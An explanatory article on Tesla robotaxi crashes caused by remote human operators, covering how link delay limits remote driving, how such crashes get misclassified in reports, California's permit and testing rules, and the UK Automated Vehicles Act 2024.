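Two of the 17 crashes happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In one, in July 2025, a robotaxi had stopped on the right side of an Austin street and did not start moving again. The monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control. According to Tesla's narrative, quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the operator gradually sped up, turned towards the left side of the street, and drove "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence". The car was travelling at 8 mph, and the monitor had minor injuries.

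In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator took over and drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. WIRED puts both monitors in the passenger seat, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel. The seat matters less than who was driving, and Tesla's narratives make clear that it was the remote operator.

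In a third case, in Houston in May, the operator was helping a car out of a dead-end street when the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Motorhead counts five such crashes by November, and in at least four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision. That is expected, because companies don't file crash reports about successful interventions. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators drive, as Electrek acknowledges, so five crashes could be a small or large share of their interventions.

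Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating the car over a data link. With remote advice, the automated driving system (ADS) still drives the car and can reject a suggestion if it detects something in the way. A bad suggestion can still cause trouble, particularly if the software has also misinterpreted the scene, but the car continues to detect obstacles and can brake without waiting for a signal.

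Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its staff had never driven its cars remotely in traffic. Its only remote-driving tool lets specially trained staff move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, and the company said it had used this tool only in training. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

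Delay makes remote driving harder. The operator sees where the car was a moment ago, and her commands reach it a moment later. She can stop in time only if

time to notice and decide + time to reach the brake + delay on the link ≤ *T* − *v*/(2*a*)

where *T* is the time to collision when the hazard appears on her screen, measured from the car's position in that image. With a total delay of half a second, a car at 9 mph travels an extra 2 metres before it responds, and a car at 45 mph travels an extra 10. Steering suffers too. An operator who doesn't see the car respond may turn the wheel further, and then has to correct both movements.

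A camera may also have blind spots or show too little detail, and the operator can't feel a wheel touch the kerb. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the two Austin crashes raise questions about what the operator could see and how long the delay was. Driving slowly limits the harm from a crash but doesn't help the operator see a hidden obstacle such as a stump.

Remote driving also changes the job of a monitor in the car, who has to supervise a person she can't see and whose plan she doesn't know. When the car in Austin began turning towards the left side of the street, the monitor could reasonably have assumed that the operator was steering around something. Waiting to find out leaves less time to stop the car, as it does when software is driving. A company should therefore decide in advance which of the two is responsible for stopping the car, and let them speak to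 each other. If there is nobody in the car, the remote driver has no human backup.

These crashes are easy to misclassify. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported that all five occurred with its automated system engaged, and in two of the reports it did not list a remote operator in the field for the driver. Anyone counting only the coded fields would attribute a person's driving to the software and miss that the software had needed human help.

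### Permission to remove the driver

California requires a company to test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy them commercially. The company needs a permit for each stage. According to the California DMV's announcement of the rules, it must also complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, and prepare a safety case.

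The required mileage can expose an immature system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. By the statistical rule of three, a car that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true crash rate as high as one per 17,000 miles. For a heavy vehicle with 500,000 crash-free miles, the upper limit would be one per 167,000 miles. The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case and on how well the department examines it. The department may consult outside experts.

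Tesla's original arrangement in Austin would not count as testing with a safety driver in California, because the state requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take physical control immediately. Companies also can't charge the public for rides during testing. Jacobs reports that Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses human drivers. Motorhead notes that Waymo and Zoox are allowed to offer paid driverless rides in the state, but Tesla is not.

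California allows remote driving but defines it separately from remote advice. For driverless testing and deployment, companies must state in their safety case the average and maximum delays between the car and its remote assistants, and explain how they tested that their operations can cope with those delays. The maximum matters more, because a link that is fast on average can still freeze when the car needs help. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If problems emerge, the department can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or operating weather without banning it.

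In Britain, companies can already test self-driving vehicles with a safety driver or operator who is ready and able to take control. Government guidance allows that person to be outside the vehicle, so someone may be supervising even when the driver's seat is empty.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for cars that need no such supervision. The government must authorise each vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally, and a licensed operator must take responsibility for journeys with no human in charge. The Act also creates permits for automated passenger services. A service that resembles a taxi needs the local licensing authority's consent. In 2025 the government said it would bring forward small pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026. It planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

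Under the Act, the government must set safety principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. A company's vehicles could crash less often than the national average and still fall short of the standard. To show that they meet it, the company would need something like Waymo's model of an attentive driver, and regulators would have to check the assumptions in that model as closely as they check the car.
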